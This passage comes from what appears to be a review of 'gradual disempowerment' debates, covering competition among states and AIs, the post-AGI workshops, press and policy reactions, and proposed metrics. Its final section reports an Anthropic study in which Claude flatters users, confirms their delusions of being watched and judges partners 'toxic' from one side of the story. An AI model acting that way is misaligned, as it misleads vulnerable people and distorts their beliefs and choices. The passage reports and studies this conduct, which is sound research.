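- They may have fragile human bodies to protect.
- They may spend resources on making sure their successors share their values, while a rival does not care what its successors want.
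- Some values may simply be easier to spread by persuasion.
- An agent that never stops to think about whether it is doing wrong may move faster than one that does.

He also warns against taking comfort from the success of liberal democracies, because about a hundred years of history covers only a few of the possible political systems.

If locusts have an advantage, the usual answer is to prevent anyone from creating them, or to stop them from growing. Carlsmith recommends this only with obvious discomfort. It might involve limits on reproduction, technology or the settlement of space, and an authority powerful enough to enforce them everywhere. That authority could become a tyranny, or behave like a guild that keeps out newcomers and stops learning. It would also have to watch itself, because any group inside it that begins to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage over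 the others, creating the same pressure towards locusts within the government.

He doubts that a world of locusts would be quite as empty as it sounds. The locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight one another, and any mind that can model itself may turn out to be conscious. Their world might also be varied, like a jungle. But he thinks a very bad outcome is plausible enough that nobody should simply let such a world come about.

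How much this matters may depend on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in space. If a small force can hold a galaxy, locusts get only the places they reach first. One commenter, replying to Carlsmith, guessed that ignoring locusts altogether would reduce the future's value by about 20% on average, but agreed that people would need serious precautions if defence was difficult. Nobody has good evidence about warfare between galaxies. The distinction between rivals who would welcome a deal and those who would not is useful much sooner, and it also applies to companies and governments.

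Carlsmith also said, in answer to a question, that there is no single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. Types can also form a loop in which each beats one rival and loses to another, as male side-blotched lizards in California do. Aggressive males take territory from less aggressive males. The less aggressive males can guard their mates against a third type, which looks like females, but this third type sneaks past the aggressive males. No type is evolutionarily stable, but all three survive. A society that puts its citizens first could likewise last without being the best competitor in every respect.

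### When competition makes states treat people worse

States have competed for thousands of years. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and Allan Dafoe argue that this competition can make states treat their people worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists "value erosion" among the dangers of very rapid growth, citing Dafoe's unpublished 2019 notes of the same title. The paper gives the example of countries that protect the environment, or the rights of digital beings, and fall behind countries that don't. But it also credits peaceful competition with much of human progress, because competition makes goods cheaper and favours ideas that are true or useful.

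MacInnes and colleagues set out the argument in *Anarchy as architect*, which appeared in International Studies Quarterly (2024). According to the notes that Schaeffer took at MacInnes's talk, the reasoning was roughly this:

1. A society's institutions affect how well its people live.
2. They also affect how well the society competes.
3. Competition therefore selects among institutions over time.
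4. If competition is strong enough, even a technology that looks harmless can favour institutions that make people worse off.

Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". This is harsh but understandable, because hardly anyone would deny the first two steps, and the conclusion is only that a technology *can* have this effect, which leaves open the interesting question of how often it does.

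Farming may be the oldest example. The skeletons of many early farmers are shorter and show more signs of disease than those of the foragers before them. But farming fed many more people per acre, so farmers came to outnumber foragers and took most of the good land. Kulveit and colleagues quote the article's line that "what is effective becomes mandatory". They also cite an earlier paper in which Dafoe argued that people may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a while, but that economic and military competition limits large-scale outcomes.

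Technology has also favoured good institutions in many cases. For example, the need for educated soldiers and workers gave rulers a reason to build schools. Because the effect depends on the technology, MacInnes and Dafoe's argument is a reason to ask which institutions each new technology favours, but it cannot show on its own that AI favours bad institutions. That conclusion also requires the separate claim that AI removes the state's need for its citizens.

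The argument also depends on states feeling pressure to adopt what works. *Technological change and the international system* finds evidence of this pressure in two hundred years of data. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, and governments promoted adoption partly because they worried about rivals. The same evidence implies that the pressure would be weaker with only one or two dominant powers.

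Liam Patell, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, answered MacInnes directly. He used evolutionary game theory to argue that equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare can emerge under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

A textbook calculation, separate from Patell's model, shows how two rivals could manage this without a treaty. Suppose the states in the arms race meet repeatedly, with a probability *d* of another round after each one. Each keeps its human officers as long as the other does. If one cheats, both use AI from then on. If neither cheats, each can expect a total of 8/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats gets 10 once and 4 in every later round, for an expected total of 10 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the officers is at least as good whenever *d* is a third or more, so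 rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time have good reason to keep them.

If cheating wins the contest outright, the other state can no longer fight back, and the cheat would get 10 in every later round too. Cheating is then the better choice for any value of *d*. Threats of retaliation deter cheating only if each state could still fight back after being cheated, and a sudden lead in AI might take that ability away from one of them.

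Having more states also makes an agreement harder to keep. If each state has a 95% chance of keeping its promise for a decade, there is a 90% chance that two states both keep it, but only a 36% chance that twenty all do. A larger group may struggle to punish one cheat without abandoning the agreement. But having fewer states is not always safer, because in a world of two, there is no third state to side with the victim.

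Even in the favourable case, it is also an equilibrium for both states to use AI from the start. Patell's argument suggests that competition need not ruin people, but it doesn't show that the United States and China would end up in the good equilibrium, or that they would look after other countries' citizens.

### Parents and children

Patell's rivals can protect their citizens because neither can safely ignore the other. The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers cases where one side is far stronger. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he expects future beings to differ enormously in intelligence and power, and proposes "healthy asymmetric" relationships, such as those between parents and children, as a model for living together.

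This is an attractive account of what would be good for people. Children have very little power over their parents, yet most are loved and well treated. A child who depends on a good parent is better off than one who has to bargain for every meal. If people can't remain the equals of their machines, the best they can get may be machines that care about them.

It is less clear why such care would last. Parental love survived evolution partly because children carry their parents' genes, so neglectful parents tended to leave fewer descendants. An AI would gain nothing comparable by caring for people. Developers could build the care in, but they would then need to keep uncaring AIs from outcompeting caring ones.

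Children also grow up. They can eventually judge how their parents treated them, and they may look after those parents in old age. People living under superintelligent guardians would stay dependent permanently, more like adults who cannot manage their own affairs. Courts usually supervise those adults' guardians because some guardians steal from the people in their care. Somebody at least as capable as the AIs would have to supervise them in the same way.

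According to Schaeffer, when an audience member asked how to get love and care started, Ngo said that an earlier version of the idea was an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable counted. He said he was now trying to combine it with modern ideas of equality, and that this was new ground with a lot of work left to do.

### Millidge on values that come from competition

Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), he imagines trillions of AIs competing with none in charge. He thinks this could produce values much like human ones, because competition also produced human values. Many other writers expect such a world to destroy everything except the urge to multiply.

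Plankton compete for much the same light and nutrients, yet no single species has replaced the rest. Millidge gives several reasons. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for others, and improving an ability usually brings diminishing returns. Each species also creates openings for others, if only as food. When one becomes very common, its rivals gain more from specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Millidge compares it to politicians banding together against whoever is getting too powerful.

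In Millidge's account, kindness and friendship arose because groups that cooperated beat individuals who fought alone. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who gains so much power that they no longer need to cooperate. Societies then turned these drives into teachable ideas such as justice, honour and duty. Language models learn from writing about these ideas, so Millidge thinks they begin with a good understanding of them.

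He doesn't claim that this happens everywhere. He lists six conditions, and AI could change all of them.

| Condition | Why it encourages cooperative values | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The weak can join forces against a bully | One AI may become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from cooperation | Agents have something to offer one another | AIs that each want a single thing may have little to trade |
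| A need to prevent cheating | Many values exist to stop it | AIs that can read one another's minds may make it impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats pay for it later | AIs probably remember better than people |
| Communication | Agents can negotiate | AIs may exchange thoughts directly, or even merge |
| Limited computing power | Agents need simple rules, such as not stealing | AIs may work out in each case whether stealing pays |

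Some of these changes would make AIs cooperate better than people do, but the AIs might cooperate without having anything a person would call a value. If an AI never steals because it calculates each time that it would be caught, others can trust it only as long as it expects to be caught.

Easy cooperation could also end the competition that Millidge relies on. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to trust generals who might want his throne, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself instead. Separate AIs might therefore join into larger and larger "super-minds", as single cells once joined to form animals, and Millidge thinks the world becomes more likely over time to end up with only one. He hopes such a mind would have fairly decent values, because it would have to offer something to each mind that joined. The speed of light would limit its size, since a mind as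 large as the Earth's orbit would need minutes for a single thought.

His account is weakest on whom the values would cover. People are kind, loyal and just to one another, but they kill more than 70 billion chickens a year. Their cooperative values came from competition among people, in which chickens had no bargaining power. AIs could likewise develop friendship and justice among themselves while leaving people out. Carlsmith raised this doubt about similar hopes, pointing out that an agent may gain from being nice to its partners without being nice to the weak. Of Millidge's conditions, people would be least likely to meet the first, roughly equal power.

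Duvenaud admits he has no good answers about what people should do. He suggests aligning as many AIs as possible, even to different people's values, so that the aligned ones can unite against the rest. He also hopes people could connect their brains to computers and take part directly in the AIs' society. That might work for those who did it, though they might have to change a great deal to keep up.

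### A green belt for people

Duvenaud has considered a more modest arrangement, in which machines take most of the universe and leave people the Earth. He told Filan that thoughtful people had suggested this to him and that he found it plausible. He compared it to a green belt, the ring of land around a city where building is restricted. The city has to become rich and organised early enough to protect the forest beside it.

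The comparison fits the economics well, because the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A machine economy that collected the rest would lose very little by leaving the Earth its share. Duvenaud pointed out that the loss would still be enormous in absolute terms, because the Earth's matter could instead run computers that simulate trillions of happier lives.

But machines would start on Earth, where a reserve covering half of the land would take away half of what they could use. The reserve would therefore take the largest share of their resources just when people needed to establish it. Duvenaud argued that unless AI improved very quickly, many agents on Earth would want its resources for a more machine-centred economy for a long time. As Davidson stressed, a slow transition gives people more time to act, but builders could also use that time to expand into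 the land people would want to reserve.

Real green belts are less encouraging. England's cover about an eighth of the country and have lasted for decades, mainly because the people who live in and near them vote, enjoy the countryside and often own houses that would lose value if more were built, rather than for the sake of the foxes. In 2024, after a housing shortage had become a serious political problem, the government made it easier to build on parts of the green belt. People are in the foxes' position in Duvenaud's comparison, so they would need either some power of their own or machines that liked having them nearby.

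Advocates of a reserve sometimes see it as more than charity. *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes reserving the Earth or the whole solar system for people forever, partly so that they could think clearly about what to do with the rest of the universe. People would find it difficult to consider fairly whether other minds should have most of the universe while worrying that those minds would replace them. The promise of a reserve could also make people more willing to agree to the rest of the arrangement, and so might help bring it about. It would reassure them only if they had good reason to believe it.

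The kind of reserve people would get also matters. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* criticises a scenario in which robots move most industry into space to protect the Earth. It objects that the scenario assumes nature and industry must be separate, without considering whether they could share land. It also questions whether industry could leave so easily, since moving it would be expensive and people on Earth would still need goods and services. If machines stayed to provide them, the border between the reserve and industry would run through every town, and somebody would constantly have to decide which uses of land were for people.

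A green belt works because one authority controls planning permission for the whole area. A reserve for people would need similar control over every company and country with a large machine economy, since machines barred from building in one country could move to another.

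## The workshops and the spread of the idea

Duvenaud and his collaborators have organised three workshops to look for arrangements that would be good for people and also last.

| Date | Place | What the organisers asked |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Vancouver, alongside ICML | Which good equilibria are stable, if any? |
| 3 December 2025 | San Diego, alongside NeurIPS | If AI transforms society and people can control it, what next? |
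| 23–24 May 2026 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | What good stable states could people hope for, and how should they prepare? |

### Vancouver, July 2025

Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, four of the gradual disempowerment paper's six authors, organised the first workshop. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that it supported the event. The organisers selected participants from universities, industry, government, philanthropy and research organisations.

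The announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, listed questions for discussion. One was whether aligning each AI with one person could be enough to solve global coordination problems, a question Greenblatt and Duvenaud had argued about earlier that year. The announcement described its questions as empirical, which was optimistic because nobody can observe a society after AGI. But it also included the question of what evidence could show which path the world is on, and researchers can start on that now.

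Thirteen people spoke. Carlsmith and Ngo each had well over twenty minutes, but ten talks lasted eight minutes or less, so most speakers only outlined their ideas.

Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, made one of the more concrete proposals: creating large datasets of AIs acting on good values, so that later models would pick those values up by default. Language models learn by predicting text, including text about how AIs behave, so a model trained on a lot of text about lying or rebellious machines may learn that AIs usually act this way. The Sydney conversations influenced other companies' models in this way without anyone planning it. Steinhardt suggested using the same effect deliberately, and compared this to giving children moral fables.

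The amount of text needed might be manageable. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million stories of 1,500 tokens each would add only 0.01% to the training text, but they could be a much larger share of the text about how AIs treat people. It is unclear which share matters more, and companies also train their models further, which can override what the models learned from reading. Even if the fables worked, they would mostly solve the problem that the gradual disempowerment paper sets aside. An AI trained on them might be honest and considerate towards dispatchers and still replace them.

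Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford asked which AI capabilities strengthen states and which strengthen citizens. According to Schaeffer, he named four politically dangerous features of AI systems: the systems take in enormous amounts of data, reach conclusions nobody can explain, decide without a person involved, and act too fast for democratic oversight.

Barez's list is useful because it identifies what could make the people who carry out a state's surveillance unnecessary. States that watched their populations closely used to need a great many of them. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Any of them could warn a neighbour or lose a file, and when crowds entered the agency's offices in the winter of 1989–90, its officers did not open fire. Police who wanted to prevent a protest could now use an AI system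 to combine phone, payment and camera records into a list of likely organisers, and there might be no officer who could explain why a particular name was on it. The system could then cancel those people's train tickets overnight, before a judge or a newspaper heard about it.

AI can also help citizens. A journalist could use a language model to search ten thousand pages of procurement records, which would once have taken a large staff. Whether citizens or governments gain more will depend partly on who can get the models. Stephen Casper of MIT spoke about open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, and about ways to make them less dangerous once they are widely available. Such models would spread power more widely, though a government can download them too and usually has far more computers.

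Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute argued that alignment researchers have to consider the institutions that build and use AI as well as the AI itself. He also criticised the common practices of describing people's values to an AI in a system prompt or having people rank their options. For example, a patient who ranks treatment at home above treatment in hospital may want to be near her family or may be afraid of the bill. An AI can't work out from her ranking alone what she would want if the hospital were free. A hospital that charges by the night has little reason to find out, so a better description of her values would not be enough.

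Lowe's advice is sensible but very general. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, offered a way to make it more specific by pointing out that corporations, like AI systems, need constraints to make them act for the public good. Members of the audience suggested studying how companies go wrong and what has corrected them. Auditors, courts and shareholder votes would be obvious places to start. They all depend on people whom a company can't easily ignore, so researchers would have to ask which of them would still work if a company could ignore those people.

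Among the other speakers, Anna Yelizarova, who leads the Windfall Trust, sorted economic scenarios by whether AI replaces workers or helps them and whether access to AI is restricted or open. Beatrice Erkers of Existential Hope described two possible futures, one in which people coordinate to limit autonomous AGI and use AI as a tool, and one in which technology develops in a decentralised way. Aviv Ovadya considered how democracies might use AI delegates, and Tianyi Alex Qiu presented data on how AI output and human writing influence each other.

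### What Duvenaud found missing

Duvenaud said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI", and that the best plan still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights held. One reader replied that people's access to AI should depend on something other than money, so that capital would not decide everything, but admitted that this would be hard to put into practice or even agree on.

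He also wished that he and the other organisers had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. He thinks experts speculate too little, perhaps because it looks amateurish. The format may have been partly responsible, since eight minutes is hardly enough to state and defend a hypothesis.

An invented example shows what he was asking for. Almost nothing could refute the claim that competition may make states treat their citizens worse. Someone could instead predict that, by 2040, the rich countries that have automated most will have cut school spending more than other rich countries have. That prediction may well be wrong, but people could argue about it now and check it later.

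He had hoped the workshop would make people realise that there was no plan, but he also feared it would "make it seem like experts are calmly handling the situation". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's own report could easily give that impression to anyone who skipped Duvenaud's comments, because it lists the talks with their running times and praises the value of diverse perspectives. He saw no easy way round the problem, because he thought a conference about whether to panic would achieve little and attract few people.

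### San Diego, December 2025

In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, their call for applications to the second workshop, Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) assumed that AI would eventually be transformative and that people would be able to control or align it. The other organisers were Kulveit, Casper and Maria Kostylew. The workshop was free but invitation-only, and its themes closely matched the 2025 paper's themes of the economy, culture and states.

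Assuming that people can control AI saves a lot of time, because otherwise a discussion of, for example, pensions can turn into one about rogue AI. Not everyone who attended believed the assumption, though. One organiser described a productive tension between people who think alignment is easy and want to solve the remaining problems, and people who think it is hard and hope that discussing what comes afterwards will persuade everyone to stop building AGI.

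Anton Korinek spoke about the economics of transformative AI. The paper had drawn on his simulations with Suh. The same organiser took from him the advice to talk about relative prices instead of lower costs. Suppose AI cuts the price of a pair of shoes from 50 dollars to 5, while a cleaner's daily wage falls from 100 dollars to 5. The shoes are 90% cheaper, but she now has to work a whole day to buy them instead of half a day. Someone who lives on dividends might welcome the same change.

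Yelizarova returned to discuss what a universal basic income would involve, and the organiser was struck by how expensive a global one would be. Paying eight billion people $10 a day would cost about $29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the world now produces. A reader objected that 1% of the AI companies would be enough to give everyone on Earth a much better life after superintelligence. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, the payments would indeed cost only about a quarter of 1% of it.

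The organiser accepted that the payments might cost only a small part of a future economy but thought the transition would be fragile. People would have to arrange the payments before the money existed, or afterwards, when those who needed them might have little leverage. This seems a better objection than the cost, and it applies especially to people in countries with no large AI companies to tax.

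The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* also included Deger Turan, another of the paper's co-authors, on "Concrete Mechanisms for Slow Loss of Control". Davidson had complained that the paper lacked such mechanisms, and Duvenaud had wanted more precise hypotheses after the first workshop, so the title at least suggests that the organisers were trying to be more specific. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and speakers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind were on the programme too. Duvenaud, Kulveit and the other organisers later helped transcribe and edit Beren Millidge's talk on competition, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*.

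The organiser thought that nobody had good answers yet, but that people were beginning to agree on useful ways of approaching the question. Another participant recalled fairly little specific, technical discussion of economics or politics, and thought this was mostly because it is nobody's job to think about these questions.

The organiser also noticed that people who had become more hopeful mainly said this was because others were working hard on the problem, while those who had become gloomier had mostly done so by thinking about it themselves. Seeing colleagues at work is a weak reason for hope, since it shows very little about whether the problem has a solution.

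### Berkeley, May 2026

The organisers planned the third workshop for two days and devoted one of its themes to AIs themselves. In the announcement, also called *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they asked how AIs would think about themselves, what it would look like for them to act independently in the economy, and where their values would come from. The earlier workshops had focused more on what would happen to people.

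The programme included two people who had anticipated the 2025 paper. Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, was to speak on "A typical, reasonably-good future", something Duvenaud had said nobody could describe. Andrew Critch, who came up with the production web, was to speak on "Schelling Goodness". David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, chose the mechanics of pausing AGI as his topic, so this time the organisers made room for discussion of delaying AGI.

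Seb Krier's title, "Coasian Bargaining at Scale", refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining is free and everyone's rights are clear, people will reach an efficient agreement whoever holds the rights at first. Suppose a data centre's noise bothers a thousand households. Each would pay 50 dollars to be rid of it, and quieter fans cost 30,000 dollars. The households could pay 30 dollars each and all be better off. Nobody wants to organise a thousand neighbours, but their AI representatives might do it in a minute.

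The households pay in this example because the company has a right to make noise. If they had a right to quiet, the company would have to pay for the fans instead. Cheaper bargaining would help people use the rights and money they have, but it would do little for anyone who has already lost both.

The announcement shows what the organisers wanted people to discuss, which is weaker evidence of progress than a set of conclusions would be.

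Other groups have begun holding meetings with similar names. The *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, at a machine learning conference in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, was about how scientists could do research that would still matter after AGI. Existential Hope, the group Erkers represented in Vancouver, runs the Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, a meeting on positive futures alongside ICML 2026 in Seoul. It starts from the futures that the heads of leading AI companies have described, such as a century of progress in biology within a decade. The aim is to find ways to share the benefits, while Duvenaud is more concerned with why anyone would keep sharing them.

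### Podcasts and the press

The press covered the paper within weeks. In February 2025, The Decoder's *Study warns* summarized it fairly and credited a team led by Kulveit and Douglas. But the article called the paper a study, which may have led some readers to expect new findings instead of an argument.

Duvenaud has done much of the explaining on podcasts. Besides his long interview with Wiblin, he appeared on the Future of Life Institute's episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* in late 2025, where he discussed how property rights might erode and why aligning AI with humanity could become unpopular.

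The idea also spread locally. *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025), a set of notes on a talk for beginners that July, contrasts it with the usual story, in which AI becomes more powerful and seeks influence, and people lose. In gradual disempowerment, people lose because those who already have influence use the more powerful AI. The speaker illustrated this with a future in which people become managers of AIs, turn to AI companions and have less and less first-hand knowledge.

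The two-line version is easy to remember, but it omits the paper's point that influential people may eventually lose control too. Without that point, influential people using AI while everyone else loses could simply be a power grab.

By October 2026 the idea had reached American network news. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* traces the term to a paper published in early 2025 and quotes Kulveit, one of its authors. It largely accepts the argument and illustrates it with an imaginary hammer company whose owner likes her workers but has to replace them once a rival buys faster, cheaper robots.

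CBS News also emphasises the loss of human skills, which plays a smaller part in the paper. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, warns that people lose skills they don't practise and can then no longer fix the systems they depend on. She recommends "strategic friction", which means keeping people involved at set points in the work.

This is good advice for any organisation worried that its staff will forget how to do their jobs. However, people could keep all their skills and still lose their influence, as the hammer makers do when they are dismissed. If their employer keeps them on to provide friction, her hammers will cost more than her rival's, so the measure would probably have to be compulsory for every company in the market.

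Ezra Klein made a similar argument in The New York Times, according to Fakti's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer*. He imagines a trade in which people get cheap energy, new medicines and entertainment, and give up their leading role in production, science and government. He thinks a "gradual loss of control" is more likely than machines suddenly turning on people. Fakti's summary mentions neither the 2025 paper nor Duvenaud.

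Klein takes the danger seriously but leaves open whether the trade would be worth it. He also discusses Jacob Coxon, who has filed whistleblower complaints at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon expects a world with no jobs and high universal incomes, which he calls a utopia. Kulveit and colleagues would probably call it relative disempowerment and ask how long the incomes would last.

### Policy debate

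Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, discussed the question in a lecture at Harvard in the autumn of 2026. He described a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and invest its money, while human managers only slow it down. Competition would push the managers to step aside, even if no machine rebelled and no owner wanted people to lose power. Kulveit and colleagues had published nearly the same argument as a warning, but Ball said many people already expect this outcome and called it a "silent consensus" that they whisper about or leave unsaid.

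Ball accepts that the pressure is real but rejects the outcome. Some people reply that humanity doesn't control the world now, so it has nothing to lose. Ball agrees that nobody is in charge, but points out that no other species seriously competes with people for control over resources. He bases humanity's claim to its position on history, not intelligence, because people built the civilization that machines would inherit. He adds that a citizen does not lose his standing just because his neighbour has better judgement.

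That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks machines should govern simply because they are cleverer. It also gives people a reason to value making their own decisions even when Davidson's aligned AI could make better ones. It does less to address competition, because a rival can ignore even a just claim. Ball concedes that it is hard to describe how people would stay in control alongside far more intelligent machines.

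Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon, at the research organisation RAND, have modelled how AI could erode human agency. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux describes three ways this could happen. AI can replace people in a decision, join the group that decides, or control the agenda by choosing which options people see.

He considers agenda control the most subtle. Suppose a town council has to choose a site for a school, and an AI system reduces forty possible sites to three. The councillors debate and vote, and may reject the system's top recommendation, but they never hear about the site they would have liked best. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations. This would help show whether officials simply approve whatever they receive, but it would not detect the options the system had already removed.

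The idea of handing society over to AI has also entered arguments about regulation. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He wanted a future that gives all people more agency, which he thought would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path. But his warning was mostly about AI that improves itself until nobody can control it, and the politicians who responded focused on that danger. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

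A long enough pause could prevent both dangers, but a ban on superintelligence alone might not prevent gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues expect incremental improvements in AI to be enough to cause it. Companies could keep replacing people with systems that the ban allowed. Klein cited Meta's assistant, Muse, as an example of how people already hand over everyday decisions. Muse can read a user's email and bank accounts, answer messages and make reservations.

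## Measuring loss of influence

Much of the dispute about gradual disempowerment would be easier to settle if anyone knew how much influence people have now and whether it is falling. Kulveit and colleagues proposed metrics for the economy, culture and politics, but acknowledged that many of these systems have no external reference point. Researchers cannot check a metric against a society where people are known to have exactly half of the influence, as engineers can check a thermometer against freezing water.

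### What the 2025 paper wanted measured

Economists already track labour's share of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues want them to track AI's share too, as a category separate from labour and capital. Standard national accounts have no such category. If a law firm's software drafts a contract and a partner checks it, the accounts divide the fee between wages and profits without recording how much of it is due to the software.

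AI's share of GDP can also mislead because it depends on prices. Suppose AI translates 900 pages at 10 cents each, and people translate 100 difficult pages at 20 dollars each. AI does 90% of the translation but brings in only about 4% of the money. Its share of GDP could therefore stay low while companies came to depend on it for most of their work. A rising share would suggest that income was moving away from wages, but it wouldn't show who controlled that income. If ordinary households owned the AI, they might have lost very little.

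Two other questions in the paper are what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Spending is easier to count than decisions, because payments leave records, while a person usually signs off on decisions. One board may approve a factory after hours of argument and another because the software recommended it, and the minutes could look much the same. Counting how often people override AI, as Boudreaux suggests, would help a little, but a low rate could mean either that the managers have stopped thinking or that the software is usually right. An auditor could find out which by slipping in a few bad recommendations and counting how many the managers catch. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, with fake images of weapons.

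For culture, Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI have become. They also want tests of whether models can move people emotionally, write persuasively or invent new ideologies. AI's share of content is hard to measure because authorship is often mixed, as when a novelist plans the plot and a model writes the descriptions, and because AI-detection software makes mistakes. It also matters how much of the content people consume. If AI made 90% of the songs on a streaming service but they got only 1% of plays, listeners would still mostly be choosing human music. A rise in AI's share of plays would show that people had a smaller part in making culture, though they might still decide what became popular.

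*Gradual Disempowerment* uses the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand their laws. Researchers can easily count words and cross-references, but many long laws predate AI, and a short law can be harder to apply. For example, "The agency shall set benefits using the approved model" is a clear sentence, but no citizen could use it to work out what she is owed. A more direct test would be to give people a real law and have them work out, without AI, what it requires of them. If fewer succeeded each year, people would be losing the ability to challenge the state on their own.

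Kulveit and colleagues also want to know whether traditional democratic mechanisms still affect what governments do. Researchers can compare opinion polls with later policy, but the two would also match closely if a government used AI to change voters' minds.

Feedback between systems may be the hardest thing to measure. The paper suggests watching AI's role in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying. Suppose AI companies' profits, their lobbying budgets and the number of laws in their favour all rise for five years. Feedback could explain this, but so could AI becoming more useful. The case for feedback would be stronger if the places with the most lobbying later passed the most favourable laws, and profits then grew faster there than elsewhere.

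All these metrics need a way to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, a problem the paper leaves to future research. An official who uses AI to read ten thousand complaints may serve the public better than one who reads fifty without it. But a count of AI use in government would include both that official and one who lets the AI decide every complaint.

### The study of Claude conversations

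Researchers have made more progress in measuring individuals' loss of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations between people and Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic led the project, did all the experimental analysis and wrote most of the paper. His colleague Miles McCain helped with the technical work. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who both co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, supervised the project and helped with the writing and framing. ICML listed the paper among its 2026 posters.

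The study is about situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the land is only scrub. It might pressure her into putting jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or it might write a public comment that doesn't express her view, which she submits because she is short of time.

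The researchers usually couldn't see what users really valued or what they did after closing the chat, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. Any doctor could abuse their control over a patient's access to drugs and their role in explaining the illness, although a good doctor doesn't.

The conversations took place on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. For example, agreeing with a user that the government is plotting against him counts as severe distortion of beliefs. To protect users' privacy, the researchers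 read summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The 95% figure therefore gives little support to the exact rates of severe cases. The first filter also removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that people would have kept, so the true rates may be a little higher.

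Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. Rates were also higher among users who were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

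Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing too readily. Some users described ordinary technical glitches as proof that somebody was watching them, and Claude replied "CONFIRMED". It also called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. In other conversations, it wrote complete romantic messages, with emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users had generally asked for this help and rarely objected to it.

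Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In about 720 conversations, or 0.048% of the total, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it. That is roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a relative a message that Claude had drafted and then telling Claude "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot.

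### Whether the problem is growing

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the company released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise took several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain it either.

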